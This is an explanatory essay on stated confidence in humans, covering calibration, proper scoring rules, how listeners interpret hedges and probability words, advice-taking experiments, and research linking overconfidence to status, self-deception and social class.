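# Stated confidence: how status and politics shape it, how audiences weigh it, and what it does to disagreement

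## What stated confidence is and how it is measured

Stated confidence is how sure a speaker says or shows they are of a claim, in words, numbers or manner. It can differ from how sure they actually are. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, each think there is about a 70% chance that a restaurant is open on Monday. Ana says, "It's definitely open." Ben says, "I think it's open, but we might want to check." A third colleague who hears them both and knows nothing about the restaurant may well conclude that Ana knows more.

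Philosophers use the word "credence" for the probability that a person privately gives to a claim. Ana and Ben have the same credence, 70%, and differ only in stated confidence. Accuracy is separate and depends on whether the restaurant is actually open, so Ana and Ben are either both right or both wrong. Researchers can record what people say and check the facts, but they cannot observe credence directly. They have to ask people for it, usually in private and sometimes with a reward for accuracy, and hope that people then have little reason to misstate it.

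### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence prove true. Measuring this takes many claims, because a single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right level of confidence. If a speaker says "90%" about each of 100 claims and 70 prove true, their confidence was 20 percentage points too high. The same speaker might be well calibrated on claims made at 60%, so researchers group claims by stated confidence and check each group separately.

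People often do badly on such tests. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, describes a quiz in which 200 people picked the larger of two American cities and rated their confidence in each answer. Their average confidence was 75%, and 45% of their answers were right. (Coin-flipping would have got 50%, so the questions probably tended to mislead, and the gap owes something to them as well as to the people.)

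Confidence that runs higher than accuracy warrants is overconfidence, but the word covers three different errors, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated in 2008:

- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. A student believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz and got three.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. A student believes hers was the best score in the class when half the class beat her.
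- Overprecision is being too sure that you know the truth. Asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, people give ranges that are too narrow. On questions of this kind, such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Overestimating one's score and overrating one's rank tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average participant saw a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Moore and Healy explain that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when guessing how others did. Say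 a student expects to score five out of ten, but the quiz is very hard and everybody scores two. She might guess three for herself and four for the rest. Without any vanity or modesty, she has overestimated her score and underrated her rank.

A finding that people "are overconfident" is therefore unclear unless it is reported with the type of error the study measured. Some tests can't be used to separate overestimation from overprecision. For example, when a person is 90% confident in their answers to two-option questions but is right less than 90% of the time, the two errors are equivalent.

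Poor calibration also doesn't prove that someone reasoned badly. Dorst imagines an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws a single coin and tosses it ten times. The reasonable confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, but either all ten tosses will land heads or none will. Calibration will be poor because all ten claims depend on the same draw. Real opinions are often linked in this way. Someone who learned geography from an outdated textbook will be wrong about many things at once because they were misinformed, not because they were rash. Dorst reserves "overconfident" for people who are surer than their evidence makes it rational to be. Most studies use the word for confidence that exceeds accuracy, because that is what they can measure.

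### A score that rewards honesty

Weather forecasters faced the problem of stated confidence early because people check their forecasts. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters were choosing forecasts that would score well over the ones they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score that removes this incentive.

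In its simplest form the Brier score, or quadratic score, counts a true claim as 1 and a false claim as 0, subtracts the stated probability, and squares the result. The answer is a penalty, so lower is better. Someone who says 90% pays 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Now let the claims be of a kind that prove true 70% of the time. Saying 90% has an expected penalty of

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25,

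while saying 70% has an expected penalty of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Honesty wins, and it wins against every alternative. If the true rate is *p* and the speaker says *q*, the expected penalty works out to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Nothing the speaker says can change the first part. The second part is the price of misreporting, and it vanishes only when *q* equals *p*. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors on both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice as large: 0.42 where this version gives 0.21.)

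Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their actual probability and by no other report. The squaring matters. A rule that charged the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome looks just as fair, but *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, points out that it pushes anyone whose credence is above 50% to claim certainty. With a true rate of 70%, the two rules compare like this:

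| Stated confidence | Expected penalty, squared error | Expected penalty, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the second rule Ana's "definitely" is the best thing to say. Under the first it is the worst of the four.

The Brier score also measures how well a speaker separates true claims from false ones, which calibration does not. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true, and one speaker says "70%" about every one of them. That speaker is perfectly calibrated but gives the listener no way to tell which claims are more likely to be true. A second speaker says "90%" about 60 of the claims, of which 54 are true, and "40%" about the other 40, of which 16 are true. This speaker is also calibrated, but the average penalty is 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the first. A listener wants both qualities, which Kolassa,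 in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, calls reliability (calibration) and resolution (how well the forecasts sort cases from one another).

Ordinary conversation has no such score. If the restaurant is shut, nobody gives Ana a penalty of 1.00 for her "definitely" or Ben one of 0.49 for his 70%, and by next week nobody may remember who said what. Ana still got to choose the restaurant. People can therefore state high confidence with little immediate penalty. Reputation might serve as a rough score if listeners remember errors and hold them against the speaker, but whether they do is an empirical question.

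### How speakers show confidence, and what listeners hear

Numbers are the most explicit way to state confidence, but even they are less exact than they look. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the linguistic research on human speakers and notes that people use multiples of five as round numbers. "A 65% chance" usually means roughly 65%, whereas "a 52% chance" implies that the speaker has calculated the figure.

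Most people express their confidence in words. Hedges, such as "probably", "I think" or "might", weaken a claim, and boosters, such as "definitely" or "I am sure", strengthen it. Speakers use them partly to report their credence, but they also boost to persuade and hedge to be polite, to soften bad news or to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. Ulmer and colleagues report that people hedge more when talking to someone of higher status.

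Tone of voice can change the message even when the words stay the same. In one experiment in *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019), speakers read the same product review aloud twice, once normally and once to persuade a listener to buy. Across the paper's experiments, speakers who were trying to persuade tended to talk louder and vary their volume more, and listeners took both as signs of confidence. Timing may also matter, since a person who speaks first can look surer than one who waits.

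Listeners disagree about what probability words mean. Average readings of the common terms look quite stable. "Very likely" averages 84% in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of medical studies, and 85% in a table of human judgments that *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles from several earlier studies. But individual readings vary widely. People use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to Ulmer and colleagues, and Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, cites a study in which readings of "not certain" ran from 5% to 70%.

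In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports containing terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely", and asked what range of probabilities the writer had in mind. To measure how much meaning was lost, they calculated how much each answer overlapped with the intelligence agencies' official range for that term. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words. Printing the official numbers in brackets after each term raised it to 66%, while a link to a table of definitions helped much less.

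Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because listeners are allowing for the speaker's motives. Doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often recognise that they are being tactful. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, although the two were equally common. This correction is sensible if doctors do soften grave news, but it leads patients to overestimate the risk when a doctor is speaking literally. Numbers would avoid much of this trouble, but speakers prefer to give words even though listeners prefer to receive numbers, a pattern Teigen calls the communication preference paradox.

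A second ambiguity is what the uncertainty is about. "I am not sure" describes the speaker's ignorance, while "It is 60% likely" makes a claim about the world, which the speaker can be very sure of. A doctor who knows from large trials that a drug helps 60% of patients cannot learn from more reading whether it will help the next one, but a doctor who cannot remember whether two drugs interact can look it up. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, found that English speakers mark this difference in their choice of words. As Teigen summarises their results, *New York Times* writers attached numbers to words such as "chance" and "likely" much more often than to "sure" and "confident", and used "sure" and "confident" more for facts that someone could already know. Participants who explained why they were "confident" cited their own knowledge or memory, while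 those who explained why something was "likely" more often cited frequencies and factors outside their control.

A Brier score ignores the distinction because it scores only the stated number. A listener should care about it, because they have reason to ask someone else if the doctor has a poor memory, but won't find a better source than the doctor with the trial data.

### Measuring what confidence does to a listener

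Psychologists usually measure how far advice moves people with an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is how far the participant moves towards the advisor's estimate, as a share of the initial gap between the two estimates.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

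In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a participant first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and revises the estimate to 155. The participant has moved 5 of the 13 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.38. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. It falls outside that range if they overshoot the advice or move away from it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) puts such cases at perhaps less than 5%.

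That example is close to typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. When two people are equally well informed and their errors are independent, giving both opinions equal weight is the better policy, so a weight of 0.39 means that people favour their own opinion more than they should. The weight was 0.32 when the advisor's description suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Stated confidence also tells a listener something about an advisor, and an experimenter can measure its effect by holding the advice fixed, varying only how sure the advisor sounds, and seeing how the weight changes.

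Different behaviour can produce the same average weight. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved four-tenths of the way towards the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it and six ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall, but that in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. The weight also doesn't show why a participant moved. They may have been convinced by the advisor, or felt that ignoring someone was rude.

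Researchers who use these tools hold four views of what they are measuring. The first is that stated confidence is evidence of knowledge, and that listeners do well to treat it that way, a practice called the confidence heuristic. The second is that confidence is a bid for status. The third is that people police one another's confidence, and that demands for humility protect the status of people who already have it. The fourth is that certainty about politics expresses allegiance to a side. These researchers disagree about whether confident speakers are penalized for their errors, whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, whether rewarding confidence leads to overconfidence, and whether groups should follow their most confident members. They also disagree about what it means when one person says 95%, another says 60%, and each thinks the other is unreasonable.

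## The view that confidence is useful evidence of knowledge

People usually sound surer about things they know more about, and this is the simplest reason to believe a confident speaker. Thomas and McFadyen's *The Confidence Heuristic* (1995) models this idea mathematically. Two people want the same outcome, but one has better evidence about how to get it. In the model, the pair do best if each speaks with the confidence their evidence warrants and the less sure one defers.

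Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between two restaurants, and this time Ana knows more. Her evidence points to the better restaurant 90% of the time, while Ben is guessing. An evening together is worth 40 to each of them at the better restaurant and 20 at the worse one, and an evening apart is worth nothing.

- If both follow Ana, each gets an average of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38.
- If both follow Ben, each gets 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30.
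- If each follows their own opinion, they end up in the same place only half the time, and each gets 19.

Ben does not have to know beforehand that Ana is better informed. If she says "definitely the noodle bar" and he says "maybe the pizzeria", they can tell from the difference whom to follow. Ben also has nothing to gain by sounding surer than he is. If he persuaded Ana to follow him, his average would fall from 38 to 30, and hers would fall too.

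*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) lists the conditions the model requires and then tests it. The two people must have common interests. Most speakers must match their stated confidence to the strength of their evidence, and listeners must find confident claims more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen thought that speakers matched their confidence to their evidence because of a social norm, but Pulford and colleagues suggest that the habit may be automatic or even instinctive. Confidence matters most when people can't easily pass on the evidence itself. If Ana can say that her sister has eaten at both restaurants, Ben can weigh that report and ignore Ana's tone of voice.

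A used-car dealer does not meet the condition of common interests. The dealer probably knows far more about the car than the buyer does, and may say with complete assurance that it is good for another five years. But the dealer profits from the sale whether or not the car lasts, and so has reason to say the same about a car that is about to fail. The buyer therefore learns very little from the dealer's confidence and does well to ignore it. Even a knowledgeable speaker's confidence is informative only if the speaker has no reason to fake it.

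### Pairs with unequal evidence

Pulford and colleagues tested the model on pairs of students who earned money by agreeing on the right answer. In the first experiment, 28 pairs tried to pick out a criminal from nine photographs. The researchers used faces because people find it hard to explain in words why two faces look alike. Each partner had a computer-generated likeness of the kind police use, supposedly from a different witness, and could not see the other's. On the critical trials, one likeness strongly resembled one of the nine faces and the other resembled none of them closely. The partners took turns having the better likeness but were not told whose turn it was. After talking for up to two minutes, each wrote down a choice. They got 40p each if both chose the culprit, 20p each if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose differently.

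Partners with the strong likeness rated their confidence at 70 out of 100 on average, compared with 57 for partners with the weak one. On 61% of trials, both partners chose the face that the strong likeness resembled, which the researchers counted as persuasion by the better-informed partner. On 32%, both chose some other face, which the researchers counted as persuasion by the less-informed partner. The pairs disagreed on the remaining 7%.

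A separate group judged the same likenesses alone, which gives a baseline for the effect of conversation. People with a weak likeness chose the target face on only 7% of trials when alone, but on 60% after talking to a better-informed partner. The worse-informed partners also had a little influence, since people with a strong likeness chose the target on 73% of trials when alone and 66% after talking. The 32% figure probably exaggerates how often the worse-informed partner won the argument. People with a strong likeness missed the target on more than a quarter of trials when alone, so they may sometimes have argued for the wrong face themselves.

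The second experiment used an easier task that gave partners less to discuss. Forty-one pairs judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. Without knowing that their targets differed, one partner saw a target close in size to one of the two shapes, and the other saw a target midway between them. In the third experiment, another 39 pairs did the same task, some face to face and others by instant message from separate rooms.

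| Experiment | Confidence with strong evidence | Confidence with weak evidence | Better-informed partner persuaded | Worse-informed partner persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 70 | 57 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes | 84 | 68 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, in person or by message | 82 | 71 | 85% | 10% |

Pulford and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs who talked face to face and pairs who sent messages. They had expected the face-to-face pairs to do better because they could hear each other's voices and see each other's expressions. The conversations were very short, and people sending messages rarely discussed how sure they were. Instead, the better-informed partner typically suggested an answer first. Partners with strong evidence did this on 73% of trials. People who suggested an answer first more often also persuaded more often. Merely speaking first, for instance to ask what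 the other person thought, was not linked to persuasion.

These experiments show that knowledge passed from the better-informed partner to the other, as the model requires, but it is less clear whether confidence conveyed it. The researchers varied the evidence rather than confidence itself, and participants rated their confidence only after the conversation. In the face task, they could also persuade each other by describing ears and hairstyles. The results on timing are also a problem for the model, because anyone can answer first. Quick answers were associated with persuasion whether evidence was weak or strong, and in the third experiment people with dominant personalities persuaded more often when their evidence was weak. Less-informed people could therefore win some arguments by acting informed, although they did not often do so.

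### When interests diverge

*Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman, 2025) used the same shapes to test what happens when partners can profit from misleading each other. Each partner got 30 if both chose the right shape and 20 if both chose the wrong one. But if only one was right, that partner got 60 and the other got 10 or nothing. Participants played for a chance to win these amounts in pounds. A well-informed player could now gain by steering the other towards the wrong answer.

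Most players did not try to deceive their partners. Players with strong evidence first suggested the right answer on 63% of trials and the wrong one on 6%. On the other 31%, they waited for their partner to suggest something, which Pulford and colleagues interpret mostly as a way to deceive by appearing unsure. That interpretation probably counts too many people as deceivers, because the players went on to give the right answer on 86% of the trials where they waited. Better-informed partners also let the other person suggest an answer first on 27% of trials in the earlier experiment, where the two had common interests and nothing to gain from deception. By a stricter measure, players deceived their partners on roughly 7% of trials, when they ended the discussion by naming the wrong shape and then wrote down the right one.

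Mistrust cost the listeners money. When a well-informed player gave the right answer from the start and stuck to it, the partner still chose the wrong shape on about 20% of trials and got 10 or nothing. The honest player got 60 on those trials, so honest players averaged 36, compared with the 30 they would have earned if their partners had always believed them. Players who lied throughout the discussion earned even more, an average of 54. Their lies could go unnoticed because nobody learned the correct answers during the experiment.

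Speakers can also mislead by overstating or understating their confidence, depending on what they want. In an experiment by Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), people saw each other's stated confidence before deciding whether to enter a contest over who had scored higher on an IQ test. Men overstated their confidence when they stood to gain from scaring a rival off, and both men and women understated it when they stood to gain from luring a rival in. Listeners seem to allow for such motives to some extent. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) describes an experiment by Watson and Morgan in which people took less advice from competitors than from partners, and were right to, since competitors more often gave misleading advice.

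### Why people prefer the surer forecaster

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, studied how people choose between advisors who are strangers, whose motives they can't judge and whose knowledge they can't compare with their own. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors, each of whom estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the extreme advisor was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three. They thought this advisor knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought this advisor had got more stocks right.

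The two advisors had got the same number right. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), which reported the results before publication, says that the advisors judged 24 stocks and that two thirds of participants would rather have hired the overconfident one. That advisor would have been the worse choice by Brier score. Suppose both advisors were right about 16 of the 24 stocks, but the moderate one always said "70%" and the overconfident one always said "95%". The average penalty would be 0.22 for the moderate advisor and 0.30 for the overconfident one.

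Price and Stone explained the preference with a confidence heuristic, apparently without knowing that Thomas and McFadyen had already used the term. In their version, listeners assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. This doesn't require the listener and advisor to have common interests, or the advisor's confidence to be honest. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility*, this kind of heuristic is a mental shortcut. Treating confidence as a sign of quality takes little effort, and listeners may keep doing it even when information about the advisor's accuracy is available.

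MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) propose a different explanation, the presumption of calibration, in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*. On this account, listeners assume that a speaker's confidence is justified until they have evidence about the speaker's calibration, and then they judge by that evidence. People treat a new thermometer in much the same way, trusting it until it shows 30°C in a snowstorm.

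Both explanations predict that listeners will believe the more confident of two strangers with no track record. They differ over how listeners respond once a speaker has made errors, so researchers have to test that separately. In Price and Stone's study, students liked the extreme advisor even though this advisor's confidence was unjustified. This fits the shortcut explanation, but it may also fit the presumption, because Sah and colleagues suspect that the students found calibration hard to judge. Noticing the overconfidence would have meant comparing a long series of percentages with the outcomes. People who are willing to drop a presumption may still keep it when the evidence against it takes that much work to see.

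### How much a sure-sounding claim is worth

A presumption of calibration can be reasonable for a listener who knows nothing else about the speaker, but how much it justifies depends on how many speakers are honest. Suppose that a claim has a 50% chance of being right before the listener hears how sure the speaker sounds. Honest speakers sound sure in 80% of the cases where they are right and in 40% of the cases where they are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a sure-sounding claim is right:

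(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

Suppose speakers make 200 claims, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong. They sound sure about 80 of the right claims and 40 of the wrong ones. Of the 120 claims that sound sure, 80 (67%) are right. Of the 80 hesitant claims, only 20 (25%) are right. A listener who pays attention to confidence therefore learns a good deal, even though these speakers are often sure and wrong.

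Now suppose that half of all speakers always sound sure, whatever they know, and that they are right as often as everyone else. Of the 200 claims, honest speakers make 100. Sixty of these sound sure, and 40 of the 60 are right. The other speakers also make 100 claims, which all sound sure, and 50 are right. There are now 160 sure-sounding claims, of which 90 are right:

90 ÷ 160 = 0.56

A listener who can't tell honest speakers from people who always sound sure should now give any sure-sounding claim a 56% chance of being right. That is too low for the honest speakers, who are right 67% of the time when they sound sure, and too high for the others, who are right only half the time.

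Only honest speakers hesitate, so a listener should still give a hesitant claim a 25% chance of being true. This gives each honest speaker a reason to stop hesitating, because sounding sure would raise the claim's credibility to 56%. If everyone sounded sure, confidence would carry no information, and listeners should give every claim the same 50% chance they started with. Ana and Ben don't have this problem because a false "definitely" would send them both to the wrong restaurant. Where speakers and listeners want different things, something else, such as reputation, has to keep speakers honest.

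A listener who hears several claims can learn something about the speaker's honesty without checking any facts. In this example, an honest speaker sounds sure about 60% of the time, so if the claims are independent, the chance of sounding sure five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A bluffer always sounds sure. After five sure-sounding claims from a stranger, the probability that the stranger is honest therefore falls from 50% to about 7%. A single hesitation would instead prove that the speaker is honest, and the listener could then give the next sure-sounding claim the full 67% probability of being true. In real life, a clever bluffer could learn to hesitate now and then, but would have to give up some credibility each time.

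### When high confidence suggests incompetence

It is less clear how closely real listeners pay attention to how confident a speaker sounds. In five experiments, Woo varied whether advisors' wording suited the kind of uncertainty involved, either a gap in knowledge or a matter of chance. A poor match might suggest that an advisor had misunderstood the problem, but participants paid little attention to it. They responded more in other experiments where the available information was clear but the advisor sounded unsure. They often became less confident in their own answer even when the advisor agreed with it, especially if the advisor was an expert who was much less confident than they had been. They seem to have treated the expert's doubt as evidence that they had been too sure.

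Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that advisors who made several predictions seemed more expert to listeners when they were surer of some than of others. Advisors could even gain credibility by sounding less confident on average, if their confidence varied more. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a speaker who always sounds sure soon becomes suspect. Variation also suggests that an advisor can tell easy cases from hard ones.

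Palmeira and Heath's other main finding is that some people reverse the confidence heuristic. They measured how reflective people were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert than highly confident ones. The difference appeared when people rated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters. The research covered financial advice, product performance and sports results.

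Price and Stone's third experiment had pointed the other way. Students liked the extreme advisor more if they scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking. The two results may be compatible, because a person can enjoy thinking about a problem without being good at doubting the first answer that comes to mind. If so, listeners need to check whether a forecaster's confidence is plausible, because thinking harder about the forecast is not enough to protect them from overconfidence.

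A reflective listener has good reason to doubt someone who claims to be 95% sure who will win an evenly matched game. Hardly anyone could have evidence that strong, so the forecaster has probably failed to see how uncertain the game is. Being 95% sure of last week's score would not raise the same doubt. Consistent with this, Palmeira and Heath found that reflective people no longer held high confidence against a forecaster when the context suggested that the outcome was highly certain.

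## The view that confidence is a bid for status

When Ana says "It's definitely open", she gets to choose the restaurant. If she talks like this often enough, her colleagues may start asking her first, about other things as well as restaurants. She gains status, the respect and influence that others in a group grant a person. On the status view, people overstate what they know because it wins them status, and many come to believe their own overstatements.

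The view that confidence is a bid for status is compatible with the idea that confidence is useful evidence, because sounding sure can win status only from listeners who take it as a sign of knowledge. The two views differ over why overconfidence persists. If confidence is mainly a report of the speaker's evidence, speakers who find out that the report is wrong should want to correct it, whereas if it is mainly a bid for status, overconfident speakers may benefit from the error and have little reason to notice it.

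### Overconfidence and rank in groups

Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) tested the idea in six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*. They measured overplacement (overrating one's rank) by asking people to rank themselves, predicting each answer from the person's actual rank, and counting anything above the prediction as overconfidence. Suppose that people who actually rank in the middle of the group typically put themselves at the 65th percentile. Someone in the middle who says "80th" then scores 15 points of overconfidence, while someone who says "55th" scores as underconfident by 10 points, despite having overrated themselves too.

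Anderson and colleagues found that people who were more overconfident had higher status, both in groups that met briefly and in longer-lasting ones. They also manipulated people's confidence and found that this changed how much status team-mates gave them, so the link does not arise only because high status makes people overconfident.

To find out how this works, they examined which behaviours went with overconfidence and which ones observers took as signs of competence. Overconfident people spoke up more, used a confident and factual tone, and seemed calm and relaxed. Observers took these behaviours as signs of ability. People who were more able did not behave in these ways, and observers failed to recognise their ability.

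That seems to clash with the experiments by Pulford and colleagues, in which the better-informed partner usually sounded surer and usually prevailed. But those partners took turns having the better evidence, so each person's confidence could rise and fall with what they had seen. Anderson and colleagues compared different people, some of whom are surer than others whatever they know. A person's confidence may be a better guide to when they know something than to whether they know more than someone else.

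People with a stronger desire for status also overrated themselves more, and when the researchers prompted people to want status, they rated themselves higher on skills that matter for getting ahead in business. But people faced no penalty for inflating these ratings, so they may have been showing off to the researchers without believing what they said.

### Private confidence before an interview

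The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers has argued since the 1980s that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. Someone who believes their own exaggeration doesn't have to lie, and so shows fewer signs of lying. Evidence that confident people impress others can't test this theory because, as van der Weele and Schwardmann point out in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, the confident people might be deceiving others without deceiving themselves. A test has to find out what people privately believe.

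The same two economists designed one. In the main experiment, which Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, describe, 288 people in Munich went through five steps:

1. In groups of four, participants had ten minutes to solve 15 puzzles from an intelligence test. They did not learn their results until the end.
2. Half of them, the "contestants", learned that they would later meet four "employers". They could earn €15 if one employer, picked at random, ranked them among the top two in their group. The other half heard nothing about any interviews yet.
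3. Everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two. A €3 prize rewarded accuracy, and the instructions stressed that no other participant would see the answer.
4. Everyone saw a coloured ball that gave a hint. For people in the top two, the ball had a 75% chance of being black and a 25% chance of being red. For everyone else the chances were reversed. Participants then stated their confidence again.
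5. The people who had known nothing about the interviews became the employers. Each contestant sat down opposite four of them in turn and spoke a single sentence, giving the probability that they were in the top two. The employers had a few seconds to study the contestant before making their own estimate, and could win €10 for accuracy.

At the third step, contestants put their chances at 62.0% on average, and the comparison group put theirs at 57.8%. The true average is 50%, since two people in every four are in the top two. Contestants therefore overestimated their chances by 12 points on average, and about a third of that came from knowing about the interview. The gap between the groups is not statistically significant without one person in the comparison group who answered 5%. A second experiment with 400 people gave firmer evidence of the gap, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4%.

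Contestants' private confidence rose. Schwardmann and van der Weele call this self-deception because contestants who merely planned to lie could have bet on their honest belief at the third step and exaggerated only to the employers. Most contestants then gave employers a higher number in the interview than they had given in private, so they seem to have deceived the employers somewhat more than themselves.

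How far to trust the private answers depends on the prize. The computer drew a probability at random. If it was lower than the participant's stated confidence, the participant won €3 if they were in the top two. If it was higher, they got a lottery ticket with that chance of winning €3. For someone who believes 60% but says 80%, a draw of 70% leaves them with a 60% chance of the prize instead of a 70% one. As with the Brier score, the expected loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations cost very little. If all draws are equally likely, overstating by four percentage points costs about a quarter of a cent on average.

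The money alone therefore can't show that the contestants were sincere. They might have raised their private answers to avoid looking like liars to the experimenter, who would see both numbers. Schwardmann and van der Weele checked for this in the second experiment by asking contestants for their private confidence again after the interviews, with no prize. Of 200 contestants, 48 repeated the last number they had told an employer, but these 48 had not shown a reliably larger boost beforehand. The researchers also did not find that wishful thinking or guilt about lying explained the boost. It was larger among people who thought confidence helps in an interview, but that result was only marginally significant.

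The coloured ball makes it possible to test whether employers rate contestants higher for being more confident. When two contestants are both in the top two and one gets a red ball by bad luck, they are equally able on average, but the unlucky one is now less sure. They can't tell the employer about the ball, because they are only allowed one sentence. If employers rate the unlucky one lower, it must be because of how that person comes across.

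A black ball raised employers' estimate of a contestant's chances by 5.7 points. Actually being in the top two raised it by 3.9 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Each extra point of private confidence added about 0.32 points to their estimate, though the data are compatible with values from 0.07 to 0.57.

More confident contestants named higher numbers, but that explains little of their advantage. Each extra point of private confidence raised the number they named by only about a quarter of a point. Among contestants who named the same number, an extra point of private confidence still brought an advantage of 0.29 points. Employers were presumably responding to voices, faces and posture. This fits Trivers's theory well, because it is harder to fake a relaxed face than to name a higher number.

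The benefit of self-deception looks small. If a point of confidence is worth 0.32 points to an employer, the four-point boost from expecting an interview is worth little more than one. In the second experiment, contestants who learned about the interview before giving their private answer did no better with employers than those who learned about it afterwards, whose confidence had apparently caught up by the time of the interview. Schwardmann and van der Weele have shown that an audience raises confidence and that confidence persuades, but not that people who deceived themselves earned more than people who didn't.

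An audience also affected some people more than others. When participants expected no interview, the most assertive were about 17 points more confident than the least assertive. Learning about the interview made the least assertive about 12 points more confident but had much less effect on assertive people, who were already confident.

### Social class and apparent competence

If overconfidence wins status, it may also help people who already have status keep it. Belmi, Neale and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals*, argue that people of higher social class desire rank more strongly, overrate themselves more as a result, and then strike others as more competent. They tested this on 152,661 people, nearly all small-business owners in Mexico applying for loans. The applicants played 20 rounds of a memory game, then ranked themselves against other applicants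 on a scale from 1 to 100. On average they ranked themselves at 82, but their actual average was 51.

Whether the higher-class applicants were more overconfident depends on how overconfidence is calculated. The table gives the correlations between three measures of class and the applicants' answers, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The "surplus" is the measure of overconfidence that Anderson and colleagues used, and the "plain gap" is self-ranking minus actual rank.

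| Measure of class | Self-ranking | Actual rank | Overconfidence (surplus) | Overconfidence (plain gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own sense of standing in society | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Income | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Education | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

Applicants with more income or education were slightly less overconfident by the plain gap. They ranked themselves higher than other applicants did, but they also played better. The plain gap makes good players look less overconfident, because someone at the 95th percentile can overrate themselves by at most five points. The surplus is not neutral either, because it correlates at 0.98 with self-ranking in these data and so mostly measures how highly people rate themselves, whether or not they are right.

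The only sizeable link is with people's own sense of their standing, which they reported by picking a rung on a ladder. That is a self-rating too, and people who put themselves near the top of one scale may tend to do so on any other. The lender did not use the self-rankings to decide who got a loan, but the applicants may not have known that, and some may have ranked themselves higher to improve their chances.

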